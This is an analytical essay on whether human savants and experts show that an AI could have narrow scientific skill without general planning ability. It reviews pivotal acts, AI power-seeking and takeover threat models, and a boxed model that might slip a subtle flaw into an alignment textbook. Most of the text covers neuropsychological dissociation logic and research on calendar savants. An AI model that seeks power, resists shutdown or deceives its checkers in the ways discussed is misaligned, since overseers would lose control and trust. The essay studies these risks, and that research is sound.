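# Human savants and domain experts as analogies for dissociable machine competence

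## The question and the arguments drawn from human minds

People with savant syndrome have a developmental condition or brain injury and a skill far above their general level of ability. A savant may name the weekday of a distant date within seconds, or replay a piece of music after one hearing, and still need help to run a household. Experts are less uneven, but a leading chess player or mathematician may be quite ordinary outside their field. Writers on artificial intelligence use both groups as analogies for machines. If a human mind can combine one great skill with modest abilities elsewhere, an AI system might do so too, and might then perform some hugely valuable task while being too limited to endanger anyone. Psychology also provides an opposing analogy, because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which suggests that strong abilities occur together.

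The disagreement matters most to people who think that some AI system will have to do something drastic before a more dangerous one appears.

### Pivotal acts, and the claim that no weak ones exist

A pivotal act is an action that ends the period in which anyone's AI could destroy the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), defines the term more broadly to include any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would not count, because neither would stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous system. One candidate that does count is copying fifty researchers' brains into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment,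 but they would have about 27 years to think for each day that passed.

The looser term "world-altering task" means any task whose completion changes the prospects of the whole world, such as inventing a decisive technology, even if it doesn't end the danger from AI.

A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, claimed in 2022 that there are none, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a forum digest of that list, gives his core claim that an AI weak enough to be safe would also be too weak to perform a pivotal act.

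Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer who holds back only delays the danger, because computing hardware is everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Building a harmless system would not in itself stop them, so somebody would have to use AI to do so. His usual example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. People cannot do such a thing without AI, or they could do it today, so they would be relying on a system to work out what they could not.

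He also argued that nobody could let a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology (machinery assembled molecule by molecule), so a system that succeeds must carry over competence from other tasks. That competence will also extend to tasks its makers would rather exclude, just as, in his example, any method that drives red cars will drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky's argument has two separate parts, and the human analogies bear only on the second. The first is that a pivotal act takes strength, because other people will resist it. The second is his assumption that whatever ability performs the act will bring the dangerous abilities with it. If competence were separable, that assumption would fail. A machine could be enormously strong at molecular design and feeble at everything an escape or a takeover requires, so it could be strong enough to matter in one area and too weak to be dangerous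 in the others.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. One reader of the list answered that anyone with a workable idea would have good reason not to publish it, since it would probably be far outside what is politically acceptable. That seems right, so the lack of published proposals is poor evidence either way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the idea that any single contribution has to be pivotal. He thinks AI systems can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile system might have exploited to grow. He also expects AI to become useful for such work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and expects the first great technological projects to combine many smaller skills,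 each trained on tasks with quick feedback. If he is right, a narrow system would have to do much less to help.

### Why planning is the part people fear

General planning means choosing, ordering and revising steps towards a goal, in unfamiliar situations and over long periods. A chess program looks ahead through thousands of positions, but only in chess, so it does not plan in this sense.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) describes a similar property, which he calls "agentic planning". A system with this property has a model of what its actions would cause, uses the model to pick actions whose results score well against its objectives, and carries them out. His everyday example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He worries about systems that combine agentic planning with advanced capability at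 tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and an awareness of what gaining power over people would make possible.

The argument for singling out planning is that money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any objective. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to find reasons to acquire them, and to avoid being switched off, even if its objective has nothing to do with power. Carlsmith notes that contamination from a nuclear accident spreads and is hard to remove, but does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a planner whose objectives conflicted with theirs would. He grants that systems that do not seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits that harm, and people can step in.

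Knowledge alone doesn't give a system that incentive. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler illustrates this with a translation system in his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). To translate really well, the system would need to know history, chemistry and human motives, perhaps better than any person does. Yet it would still be a function from one string of characters to another, and Drexler doesn't consider that an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can separately limit what a system knows and how far ahead it plans. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.

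Knowledge can still be harmful. A system that only answers questions about pathogens could help a murderer, but a human would be doing the planning, so the danger would be misuse rather than loss of control.

The boundary is also less clear than these examples suggest. Carlsmith lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways his argument could mislead, and one of his examples of agentic planning is designing a component of a particle collider. Much of the work in a world-altering task is similar. A safe narrow system would therefore have to lack *general* planning, though it would probably still need some ability to plan.

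### The argument from savants and the argument from correlation

Written out, the argument from savants and experts has four premises.

1. Some people combine exceptional competence in one domain with limited general planning.
2. So the two are separable in the human mind.
3. What is separable in humans is separable in machines.
4. The separable competence is enough for a world-altering task.

If all four premises hold, a machine could perform a world-altering task without the planning ability that would make it dangerous. Premise 1 is a question for psychologists, and it requires more than uneven ability. A brilliant calculator who has poor language but plans well does not support it. Premise 4 depends on the task. Some isolated skills, such as quickly naming the weekday for a given date, are not world-altering, so the defender has to show that a skill suited to a world-altering task can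 exist without planning ability, not just that some skill can.

Premise 3 extends the argument from brains to software, and people who distrust such analogies altogether have objected to it. *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, a forum post, describes a factory owner who tells a superintelligent AI to improve efficiency and comes back to find it planning to take over the country. A person who did that would seem badly confused, but the machine may understand exactly what the owner meant and have no motive to act on it. The post concerns odd motives rather than missing skills, but it exposes a risk in the savant comparison, since a machine may lack a deficit that the same behaviour would reveal in a human.

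The opposing argument starts from the fact that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists summarise much of what the tests share in a single statistical dimension, the general factor, or *g*. The argument's further premises are that the correlation has a common cause, something in the mind that helps with every kind of problem, and that machines will share this cause. If so, a machine good enough for a world-altering task would have a great deal of it, and would therefore be good at planning too.

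Each argument needs a step from humans to machines. A critic who rejects premise 3 because brains and neural networks differ too much cannot consistently accept the last step of the argument from correlation. The human evidence for the two arguments is also compatible. Height and weight correlate, but some people are tall and thin. Savants may likewise be real exceptions to a general tendency, which leaves open whether an engineer could build such an exception on purpose.

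Many who expect capabilities to arrive together do not rely on test scores. Arbital argues that most interesting tasks need general cognitive capabilities, and treats the search for an exception as the central question for any proposal to build a limited AI. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another forum essay, goes further, claiming that a system either has general intelligence or lacks "truly transformative capabilities". In a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a system good enough at one hard task has learned the machinery that other hard tasks use. This shared-machinery argument could be true of machines even if *g* had no common cause in people.

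### Ten mathematicians and a textbook

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's list, one reader used such a comparison to propose a way of solving AI alignment. The reader suggested asking a future language model for a textbook on the subject, with the model's ability set at the level of ten Terence Taos working for twenty years. Tao is among the most accomplished living mathematicians. Present-day experts would check the textbook, and the model would stay "boxed", meaning cut off from the outside world. The reader thought that ten Taos could probably solve alignment in that time but would find it much harder to slip a malicious error past a team of experts.

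The argument starts from the uneven abilities of humans, who evolved to resist manipulation because others constantly tried to manipulate them, but did not evolve to do advanced mathematics. An AI that improved evenly at everything would therefore surpass humans at mathematics well before it surpassed them at deception. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The operators could ask the model to write several textbooks, erasing its memory each time, and compare them. To mislead the operators undetected, each copy would have to plant the same subtle flaw without consulting the others.

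Other participants doubted that a system could have the useful skill without others. One pointed out that alignment is a problem about agents and deception, so a model that solved it would have to understand both. Another argued that a safe design must also withstand attack, so its designer would need superhuman skill at finding weaknesses. This participant found it hard to see how such a designer could be bad at deceiving people. The proposer replied that some autistic security researchers are excellent at the mathematics and mindset of security but lack the social knowledge to deceive. Conversely, a participant added, the most successful manipulators they knew seemed otherwise unintelligent. Someone else hoped for a system that could design nanotechnology while staying at or below human level in every other dangerous skill.

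These are anecdotes, and they separate mathematics from *manipulation*. Ten people who spend twenty years on a book must decide which problems come first, drop approaches that fail and divide the work. That is long-term planning on unfamiliar problems, so the ten Taos fit premise 1 poorly. But the proposal does not require a mathematician who plans badly. If the proposal is safe, its safety comes from the box, the checking and the model's limited skill at deceiving people.

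Experts can also check an alignment textbook less reliably than a theorem. Christiano holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field, while Yudkowsky holds that humans could not verify such work. Christiano's case is very strong for formal proofs. But an alignment textbook would also have to show that its theorems describe the machine somebody is about to build, and experts would have to rely on their judgement to check that.

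Academic writers also draw on human savants and experts. Kilov (2026), a philosopher at the Australian National University, uses research on human expertise to question the view that true intelligence does "more with less" by using compact ideas that carry over from problem to problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI.

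### Missing knowledge and missing ability

A "narrow" person may lack either knowledge or the ability to acquire a skill. A number theorist who knows no chemistry could probably learn a good deal of it in a few years of study. A savant who cannot manage a weekly budget may be unable to learn how, despite patient teaching. The two cases can look alike from outside because both people fail the relevant test.

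Drexler built much of his view of AI on a similar distinction, between learning and competence. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he observes that people call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the expert intelligent. Learning and competence are so entangled in human life that the difference rarely matters, but software engineers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing a fixed version that performs without learning. Carlsmith similarly complains that talk of "narrow" and "general" AI conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

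The difference matters a lot for safety. A system that merely lacks knowledge of hacking or persuasion could get it from a library. Drexler's answer would be to keep learning switched off, and freezing a system does offer some protection. But a language model can use new information in its input without any change to its stored parameters, so freezing it does not fully prevent it from learning. A system that could not acquire the missing skills, even with access to a library, would be a much better candidate for a weak pivotal act.

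The human examples divide the same way. Experts provide plenty of evidence of missing knowledge, as expected of people who spent decades on one subject. Premise 1 requires examples of people whose ability to plan is itself limited, and those have to come from savants and patients with brain injuries.

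## What follows when one ability is found without another

The argument from savants begins with people who have one ability without another and concludes that the two are separable in the human mind. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued about such inferences since the 1950s. They call a single case a single dissociation when one ability is present or spared while another is absent or impaired. In a double dissociation, one person has ability A without B, and another has B without A.

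The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955, as the philosopher Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. Teuber wanted to know whether the temporal lobes were specialized for this. A patient who was poor at telling things apart by sight but normal by touch would not settle the question, because sight might be more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who was poor by touch but normal by sight. He called such a pair "what is needed for conclusive proof". Later researchers dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places, because they wanted to identify parts of the mind rather than places in the brain.

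Research on memory shows why the method impressed people. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not store new events, though he could still repeat six digits. His case fitted the theory, because he might have lost something else that long-term storage needs. But after a severe head injury, a patient known as KF could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new pairs of words normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice heard about KF from a colleague, he told her the case was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favour models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store damaged in KF.

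### One resource and two tasks

Suppose all mental tasks draw on one shared resource. Task A needs 50 units of it and task B needs 80. A person with 60 units passes A but fails B because they are 20 units short. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that separate systems perform the two tasks and that this person lacks the system for B.

Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for cases where damage spares one ability but not another only because the second is more demanding. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence of two reading systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows walking but not running.

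A second person who fails A but passes B would need fewer than 50 units to fail A and at least 80 to pass B. No amount satisfies both conditions, so this double dissociation means that the two people must differ in something besides the amount of one resource.

Test scores need more care because they come in degrees. Two patients can each do better on a different task even when both tasks depend on a single resource. For example, a mildly damaged patient might score 90% on A and 70% on B, while a severely damaged patient scores 20% on A and 40% on B. The mildly damaged patient scores higher on both tasks, and a single resource could produce these scores if performance on A survives mild damage and then collapses. Shallice pointed out that a double dissociation requires a comparison between patients, in which one scores higher on A and the other scores higher on B. A single resource can't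 produce that pattern if having more of it never lowers a score, because the patient who scores higher on A must have more of it and so can't score lower on B.

Some real patients pass this stricter test. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the computer scientist John Bullinaria describes two people with reading disorders. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

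A savant who can name the weekday of any date but cannot plan a week is a single dissociation, and naming weekdays may just need less of whatever planning needs. The opposite case is easy to find, since most adults can plan a week but cannot name the weekday of a date in 1783. Together, the two cases refute the idea that one quantity of general ability determines how well everyone does everything. But most adults have never practised naming weekdays, and practice could be all they lack. In the terms of the example, a person with 60 units and years of practice might be superb at a task that needs 50. It doesn't follow that practice would enable them to do a task that needs 80, and inventing a decisive technology may be that kind of task.

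### Double dissociations without separate systems

Showing that two abilities do not depend on a single resource does not establish that they depend on separate systems. The psychologist David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with a neural network, a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. He and Shallice had trained it to read 40 words by way of their meanings. For every word, feedforward connections carried activity from the letters towards the meaning units and produced a rough version of the meaning. Recurrent connections, which ran in a loop between the meaning units and a group of "clean-up" units, then refined it.

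Plaut then damaged the network. When he removed 20% of the connections leading from the letters, it became very poor at abstract words but stayed fairly good at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it did worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. The two patients had shown the same pattern, yet no part of the network handled only concrete or only abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they gained more from the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on an accurate initial estimate.

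Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They trained ten versions, copied each one ten times, and treated the 100 copies as patients, deleting between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Random damage to a single set of connections therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. Damage to the recurrent connections almost always hurt concrete words more, so some division of labour had developed even in this network.

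Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections differ in how much they contribute to each kind of word, and he considers it a matter of taste whether to call them modules. He also warns that small networks can be misleading, because a single unit can carry so much of the output that it acts as a module. In his own simulations, apparent double dissociations became single ones when the networks were larger. This seems to cast more doubt on the result from random damage than on Plaut's, which the different roles of the connections clearly explain.

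The psychologist Nick Chater reached a similar conclusion without a simulation in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). Some people are allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and others to peanuts but not prawns, yet nobody infers that people have a separate digestive system for each food. Two tasks can share almost everything, and a person can still lose either one without the other if each task also needs one small part of its own. Back-up strategies can have the same effect. An injured right hand ruins a person's writing but not their fruit-picking, because they can pick with the left. Injured legs ruin their fruit-picking but not their writing on a blackboard, because they can write from a chair.

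Chater's point matters for the argument about machines because a person might have scientific skill without being able to plan, even if the two abilities shared nearly all their mechanisms. In that case, a developer who copied the arrangement would have built nearly everything that planning requires, and the missing part might be easy to add.

In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner set out a framework for identifying results that would strictly rule out a single process, and they returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). They were concerned that a single process could produce a double dissociation by helping with one task and hindering another. Caution, for instance, may make a proofreader more accurate but slower, so a cautious proofreader would do better on accuracy and a hasty one on speed. Dunn and Kirsner therefore looked for a "reversed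 association", in which performance on two tasks rises together in one comparison and moves in opposite directions in another. A single process cannot produce both results if more of it always changes performance on a given task in the same direction.

In *Beyond Existence* (2003), Kadlec and van Rooij proved that a reversed association, in which two scores rise together and then move in opposite directions, can arise from two processes that are rigidly tied together. If one process has strength *p* and the other always has strength −*p*², a task that depends on their sum has the score *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. The score on a task that depends on *p* alone keeps rising. This is a reversed association, but nobody could change one process without changing the other. So evidence for two processes is not yet evidence that an engineer could have one without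 the other.

### The trouble with striking cases

Researchers also choose which cases to report. Davies describes an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses and then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted an ability as intact if it kept at least 95% of its original performance and impaired if it kept at most half. By that standard, 126 copies were impaired on irregular verbs but intact on regular ones, and only one copy showed the reverse. A paper that reported this copy alongside one of the 126 would appear to contain a textbook double dissociation, even though all the copies came from one network with a single route. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett call such cases the expected tails of a bell curve.

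Davies puts the probability of the double dissociation in this network at about 1.3 in a million, roughly the chance that two copies picked at random would form such a pair. But 13,720 copies make about 94 million pairs, 126 of which show the dissociation. Such a pair is therefore strong evidence if a researcher came across it by chance, but not if the researcher searched for it. Bullinaria remarks that the best-known patients are inevitably those with the clearest dissociations. The same bias probably affects which savants are studied, since researchers notice them for a startling skill.

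Defenders of the method have several replies. John Crawford and colleagues, in *Wanted* (2003), proposed statistical criteria for a dissociation and found in simulations that these rarely misclassified healthy people. The criteria guard against mistaking ordinary variation in test scores for a dissociation, but they don't show that a real dissociation comes from separate systems. Shallice, in his *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (1991), argued that where neuropsychologists had studied a field well, their conclusions matched those from experiments on healthy people. He took this as strong evidence that the possible artefacts were not critical. He also thought that dissociations revealed separate parts in the mind's central systems, including its supervisory functions, as well as in perception.

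Davies gives what seems to me the most convincing defence, though it claims less than Teuber did.

 No scientific theory follows from its evidence by logic alone, and he sees no reason to hold neuropsychology to a higher standard. A double dissociation supports a theory of separate systems to the extent that it is more probable on that theory than on its rivals. In symbols, for a two-system theory T2, a one-system theory T1 and a double dissociation D:

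Pr(T2 | D) / Pr(T1 | D) = [Pr(D | T2) / Pr(D | T1)] × [Pr(T2) / Pr(T1)]

If other evidence makes the one-system theory ten times as probable as the two-system theory, and the double dissociation is five times as likely if there are two systems, the odds against two systems fall from ten to one to two to one. The dissociation is then substantial evidence for two systems, but the one-system theory is still more probable. The frequency of each kind of loss can also help distinguish the theories. Plunkett and Bandelow's single network lost irregular verbs over a hundred times as often as regular ones, whereas a theory of separate systems does not require either loss to be more common. Researchers therefore learn more by counting both kinds of case than by presenting one of each.

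### Damage to a finished mind and uneven development

HM and KF had ordinary adult minds before their brains were damaged. Neuropsychologists who reason from such patients assume that damage only removes parts of the mind, and that everyone's mind had the same basic layout beforehand. Neither assumption is safe for a person whose abilities were uneven from early childhood, because that person's mind may never have had the usual layout, and they may perform a familiar task in an unfamiliar way.

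Cases where someone loses an ability and cases where someone never had it also bear on different questions. An engineer who could no longer plan after a brain injury but still designed good circuits would show that the skill can operate without planning. But the engineer may have needed planning during years of study to learn it. Davies notes that two parts of a mind may work independently and still depend on each other during learning. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) makes a similar point about language, which shapes visual processing even though the two can dissociate. A child who never planned well but still became a good circuit designer would be much better evidence that someone can learn the skill without planning.

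AI developers could train a broadly capable system and then disable its planning, or they could train a system that never learns to plan. People with brain injuries are the closer analogy for the first approach, and people with developmental conditions are the closer analogy for the second.

### Possible, common and producible

Calling two abilities "separable" can mean that one can occur without the other, that this is common, or that someone can produce it on purpose. For example, a few people have survived falls from aircraft without a parachute, which proves that survival is possible. But it is very rare, and their cases don't show anyone how to survive such a fall on purpose.

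One well-documented savant can show that a combination of skill and impairment is possible, at the levels found in that savant. To learn how common the combination is, researchers would have to test a representative group. A safety plan doesn't need it to be common, because one suitable machine might be enough, but developers do need to be able to produce the combination on purpose, check that they have succeeded, and keep the missing ability from returning. Studying savants, however many, can't show that developers can do these things. Even if no human had ever combined great scientific skill with poor planning, engineers might still find a way to build a machine that did.

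Experiments on AI systems bear on this more directly, because researchers can choose what to damage. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, a paper from October 2026, still uses double dissociation as the test of whether a network is modular. A network passes if disabling one part impairs only the first of two computations and disabling another part impairs only the second. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to six language models that had not been designed with separate parts for different domains. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and disrupted them. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different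 domains.

This experiment produced a dissociation deliberately in six models, so the worry about hand-picked cases largely does not apply. The result is still far from what a safety plan requires. Disrupting the neurons for social reasoning lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%, which left most of the ability in place. The models had also learned all four domains together before the disruption, so the experiment cannot show that a model could learn one without the others. Every task required only predicting the next word or symbol, so none tested general planning.

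## Savant skills and how they are performed

The psychiatrist Darold Treffert sorted savants into three tiers, because a skill can stand out against a savant's other abilities without being impressive compared with other people's. The lowest tier covers "splinter skills", such as memorising car number plates. "Talented" savants have a more developed skill that stands out against their disability, and prodigious savants have one that would be remarkable in anyone. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, give the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory. The argument about machines depends on prodigious savants, because a skill that is surprising only because of who has it would be little use for a world-altering task.

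Doctors used the term "idiot savant" when "idiot" was a medical term. Many autistic people also object to the modern label, "savant". They say it treats an ability as a curious by-product of a disorder when it may owe more to interest and work, and that it encourages strangers to expect a hidden gift in every autistic person, as the film *Rain Man* did. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, use "talents" and "strengths" instead of the usual names because of the discriminatory assumptions behind those names.

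The label also assumes that somebody has measured the person's general level correctly. Meilleur and colleagues' autistic participants averaged the equivalent of an IQ of 87 on Wechsler's intelligence test, much of which depends on language, and about 108 on Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Most, but not all, took both tests. The choice of test may therefore explain part of the gap between some savants' skills and their general level.

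### How common savant skills are, and in whom

Most savant skills involve music, art, calendars, mathematics, memory, or mechanical and spatial tasks. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020), about half of all savants are autistic. Most of the research concerns autistic savants.

Estimates of how many autistic people have a savant skill vary widely. The most quoted figure, about 10%, comes from a postal survey of parents by the psychologist Bernard Rimland in the 1970s. Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka (2004) used a standard diagnostic interview with parents. Patricia Howlin and colleagues (2009) combined parents' reports with scores on individual parts of an intelligence test.

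| Researchers | Autistic people | What counted as a skill | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 540 | Any "special abilities" that parents reported by post | 9.8% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 | A current skill above the person's own level and above that expected for their age | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 | An outstanding skill by the parents' report, or an exceptional score on part of an intelligence test | 28.5% |
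| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | As for Bölte and Poustka, but at any time in the person's life | 62.6% |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 | A current skill above the person's own level and the population's, leaving out memory | 25.9% |

Meilleur and colleagues' figure is nearly five times Bölte and Poustka's, although both come from the same interview, scored in the same way. Counting past skills, which Meilleur and colleagues suggest as the reason, can't explain much of the gap, because they also report that only about 5% of people had lost every skill they once had. Their participants' higher average IQ, 87 against 73, may have mattered more. Whether a study counts memory also affects its figure. Just over half of Meilleur and colleagues' participants had a special memory skill, and Daniel and Menashe did not count memory. Most of these figures rest on parents' beliefs about their children,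 and none shows how many savants are prodigious.

Savants' IQs range from severe disability to well above average. In *An investigation into the clinical and cognitive correlates of savant skills*, Bennett (2012) recounts that older definitions assumed intellectual impairment until reports of savants without it made researchers reconsider. Howlin and colleagues found no savant with a non-verbal IQ below 50. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, the children with a savant skill had an average IQ of 96, compared with 76 for the other autistic children. The savants' standard deviation was about 25 points, so if their scores followed a bell curve, roughly two thirds were between 71 and 120.

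In these numbers, autistic children with a savant skill tend to have higher general ability than those without one, which does not fit the popular picture of a great talent in an otherwise very limited mind. The definition may produce some of this difference, because a skill must exceed the population's normal level to count, and that is harder for a child with a very low IQ. But the typical savant in this sample had roughly average intelligence, and so provides little evidence that a great skill can exist without general ability.

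### The arithmetic of the calendar

Researchers have studied calendar calculation more closely than any other savant skill, partly because every question has one right answer. The arithmetic involved in calendar calculation is simpler than it looks.

Weekdays repeat every seven days, so the weekday of one date gives the weekday of another once the number of days between them is divided by seven and the remainder is counted forward. The sixth of December 2026 is a Sunday. The 17th is 11 days later, and 11 leaves a remainder of 4, so it is a Thursday. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February lies in between. The sixth of December was a Saturday in 2025 and a Friday in 2024, but a Wednesday in 2023 because 2024 was a leap year.

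A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and can be ordinary or leap, which makes 14 possible calendars. Someone who has memorised all 14, and knows which years use which, does not need to calculate. Over 28 years a date moves forward 28 weekdays for the years and 7 more for the leap days. The total, 35, is a multiple of seven, so the calendar repeats. For example, 1998 and 2026 have the same calendar, and 6 December is a Sunday in both. The 28-year cycle breaks at years such as 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year. The complete pattern repeats every 400 years.

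One sum can replace all these steps. It adds the day, a number for the month, the last two digits of the year, the number of whole times 4 goes into those digits, and a number for the century. The remainder after dividing the sum by seven gives the weekday, with 0 for Sunday, 1 for Monday, and so on. December's number is 5 because 1 December comes 47 weeks and 5 days after 1 January in an ordinary year. The century number is 6 for the 2000s and 0 for the 1900s.

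6 December 2026: 6 + 5 + 26 + 6 + 6 = 49 = 7 × 7, remainder 0

6 December 1998: 6 + 5 + 98 + 24 + 0 = 133 = 7 × 19, remainder 0

For January and February of a leap year, the answer needs a correction of one day. That is the whole method.

### Do savants calculate or remember?

Savants can rarely explain how they get their answers, so researchers infer the method from errors and response times. In calendar tasks, for example, a person who remembers the answers should be about equally quick for all the dates they know, while one who calculates them will usually take longer over distant years.

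In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire tested two autistic savants on more than 1,500 dates each. DG, a boy of nine or ten, gave the right weekday for 82% of dates between 1993 and 1998. RN, a man in his thirties, was right for 78% of dates between 1971 and 1999 but only 27% of those between 1900 and 1960. Neither savant seems to have used the calendar's 28-year cycle, which would have let them apply their knowledge of recent years to earlier ones.

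DG did best on the first day of each month, but he was evidently not counting forward from it to work out the other dates. His speed and accuracy did not fall as dates got further from the first, and while he was still learning 1993, he knew 83% of the first days but only about a quarter of the dates overall. In another test, Kennedy and Squire showed him a single month from a year he did not know. After looking for one second, he correctly answered 94% of questions about the year's other months, up from 14%, the rate expected from guessing. He had probably recognised which of the 14 possible calendars the month belonged to. RN hardly improved even after looking for 30 seconds. Kennedy and Squire suggest that both men had memorised the 14 calendars, but RN's results would fit equally well if he had learned each year separately.

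De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro (2015), in *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, describe another savant who used both methods, a young Italian of borderline intelligence called FB. He made six errors on 492 dates spread over 40 years. Past dates took him 3.3 seconds on average, however long ago they were, and often came with a memory, such as the first broadcast of a soap opera. Future dates took 23.7 seconds on average, and more distant ones took longer. He explained that for every four years he had to "move 5 days forward", which is correct because four years include one leap day.

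De Marco and colleagues then asked FB for the dates of Easter, which do not follow the ordinary pattern of weekdays and months. He knew 19 of the 21 past Easters and none of the future ones. This is good evidence that he relied on memory for past dates and calculation for future ones.

Savants who can name the weekday of a given date may often begin with memory and learn rules later. The savant Donny could do this for any year from 1 to 9999, and in 2006 Marc Thioux and colleagues proposed that he combined a large store of memorised dates with arithmetic and some rules. If they were right, there should be beginners who know dates but not the rules. *Memory, Rule, And Arithmetic In Calendar Calculation* (Thioux, Klaiman and Schultz, 2008) describes one such beginner, AVK, an autistic woman of 18 with an IQ of 90. She named weekdays more accurately than chance for dates within a span of about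 ten years, and did best for the current year and the year she first became interested in calendars. She did not know that years 28 apart share a calendar.

Some researchers doubt that savants use rules in any ordinary sense. *Non-Algorithmic Access to Calendar Information in a Calendar Calculator with Autism* (2006), by Laurent Mottron and colleagues, describes DBC, an autistic savant of normal measured intelligence. His errors fell at random through the year, and when the researchers retested him on the same dates a year later, he made different errors. He could also answer reversed questions, in which he was given the weekday and had to supply the date. The usual formulas do not work backwards, so he was probably not using one. He may have known the calendar well enough to search it in either direction.

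In 2009, Richard Cowan and Chris Frith reported scanning the brains of two calendar savants for signs of calculation. The savants' parietal lobes, at the top and back of the brain, became more active when they answered date questions, and more active still when the dates were remote. The same region was active during mental arithmetic. Cowan and Frith concluded that savants practise ordinary calculation intensively, and that what most needs explaining is why they want to. The sample was very small, however, and head movements spoiled one savant's arithmetic scans.

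A young man known as L.E. is the strongest calendar case for the argument from savants. In *Error Pattern in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, Iavarone, Patruno and colleagues (2007) found that he had severe deficits in every area of thinking they tested and little explicit knowledge of how the calendar works. He still scored well above chance on dates in past and future decades. He became slower and made more errors as dates became more remote, and most of his wrong answers were off by one weekday, which is the error a miscounted leap year would produce. Iavarone and colleagues propose that he used an "encapsulated" procedure, one that runs without help from the rest of his thinking.

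L.E. is good evidence that a person can carry out a procedure while lacking most other abilities. But the procedure is very small and requires no ability unique to savants. Tes, a British education magazine, reported a comparison in which Cowan judged that a mathematics professor's calendar skills matched or exceeded those of the savants. The professor was slower to list years that shared a feature, such as 1 March falling on a Wednesday, but kept up with the best savant on dates as far ahead as the year 820,000.

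### Prime numbers and languages

Prime numbers and foreign languages are more promising comparisons, because they cannot be reduced to 14 calendars.

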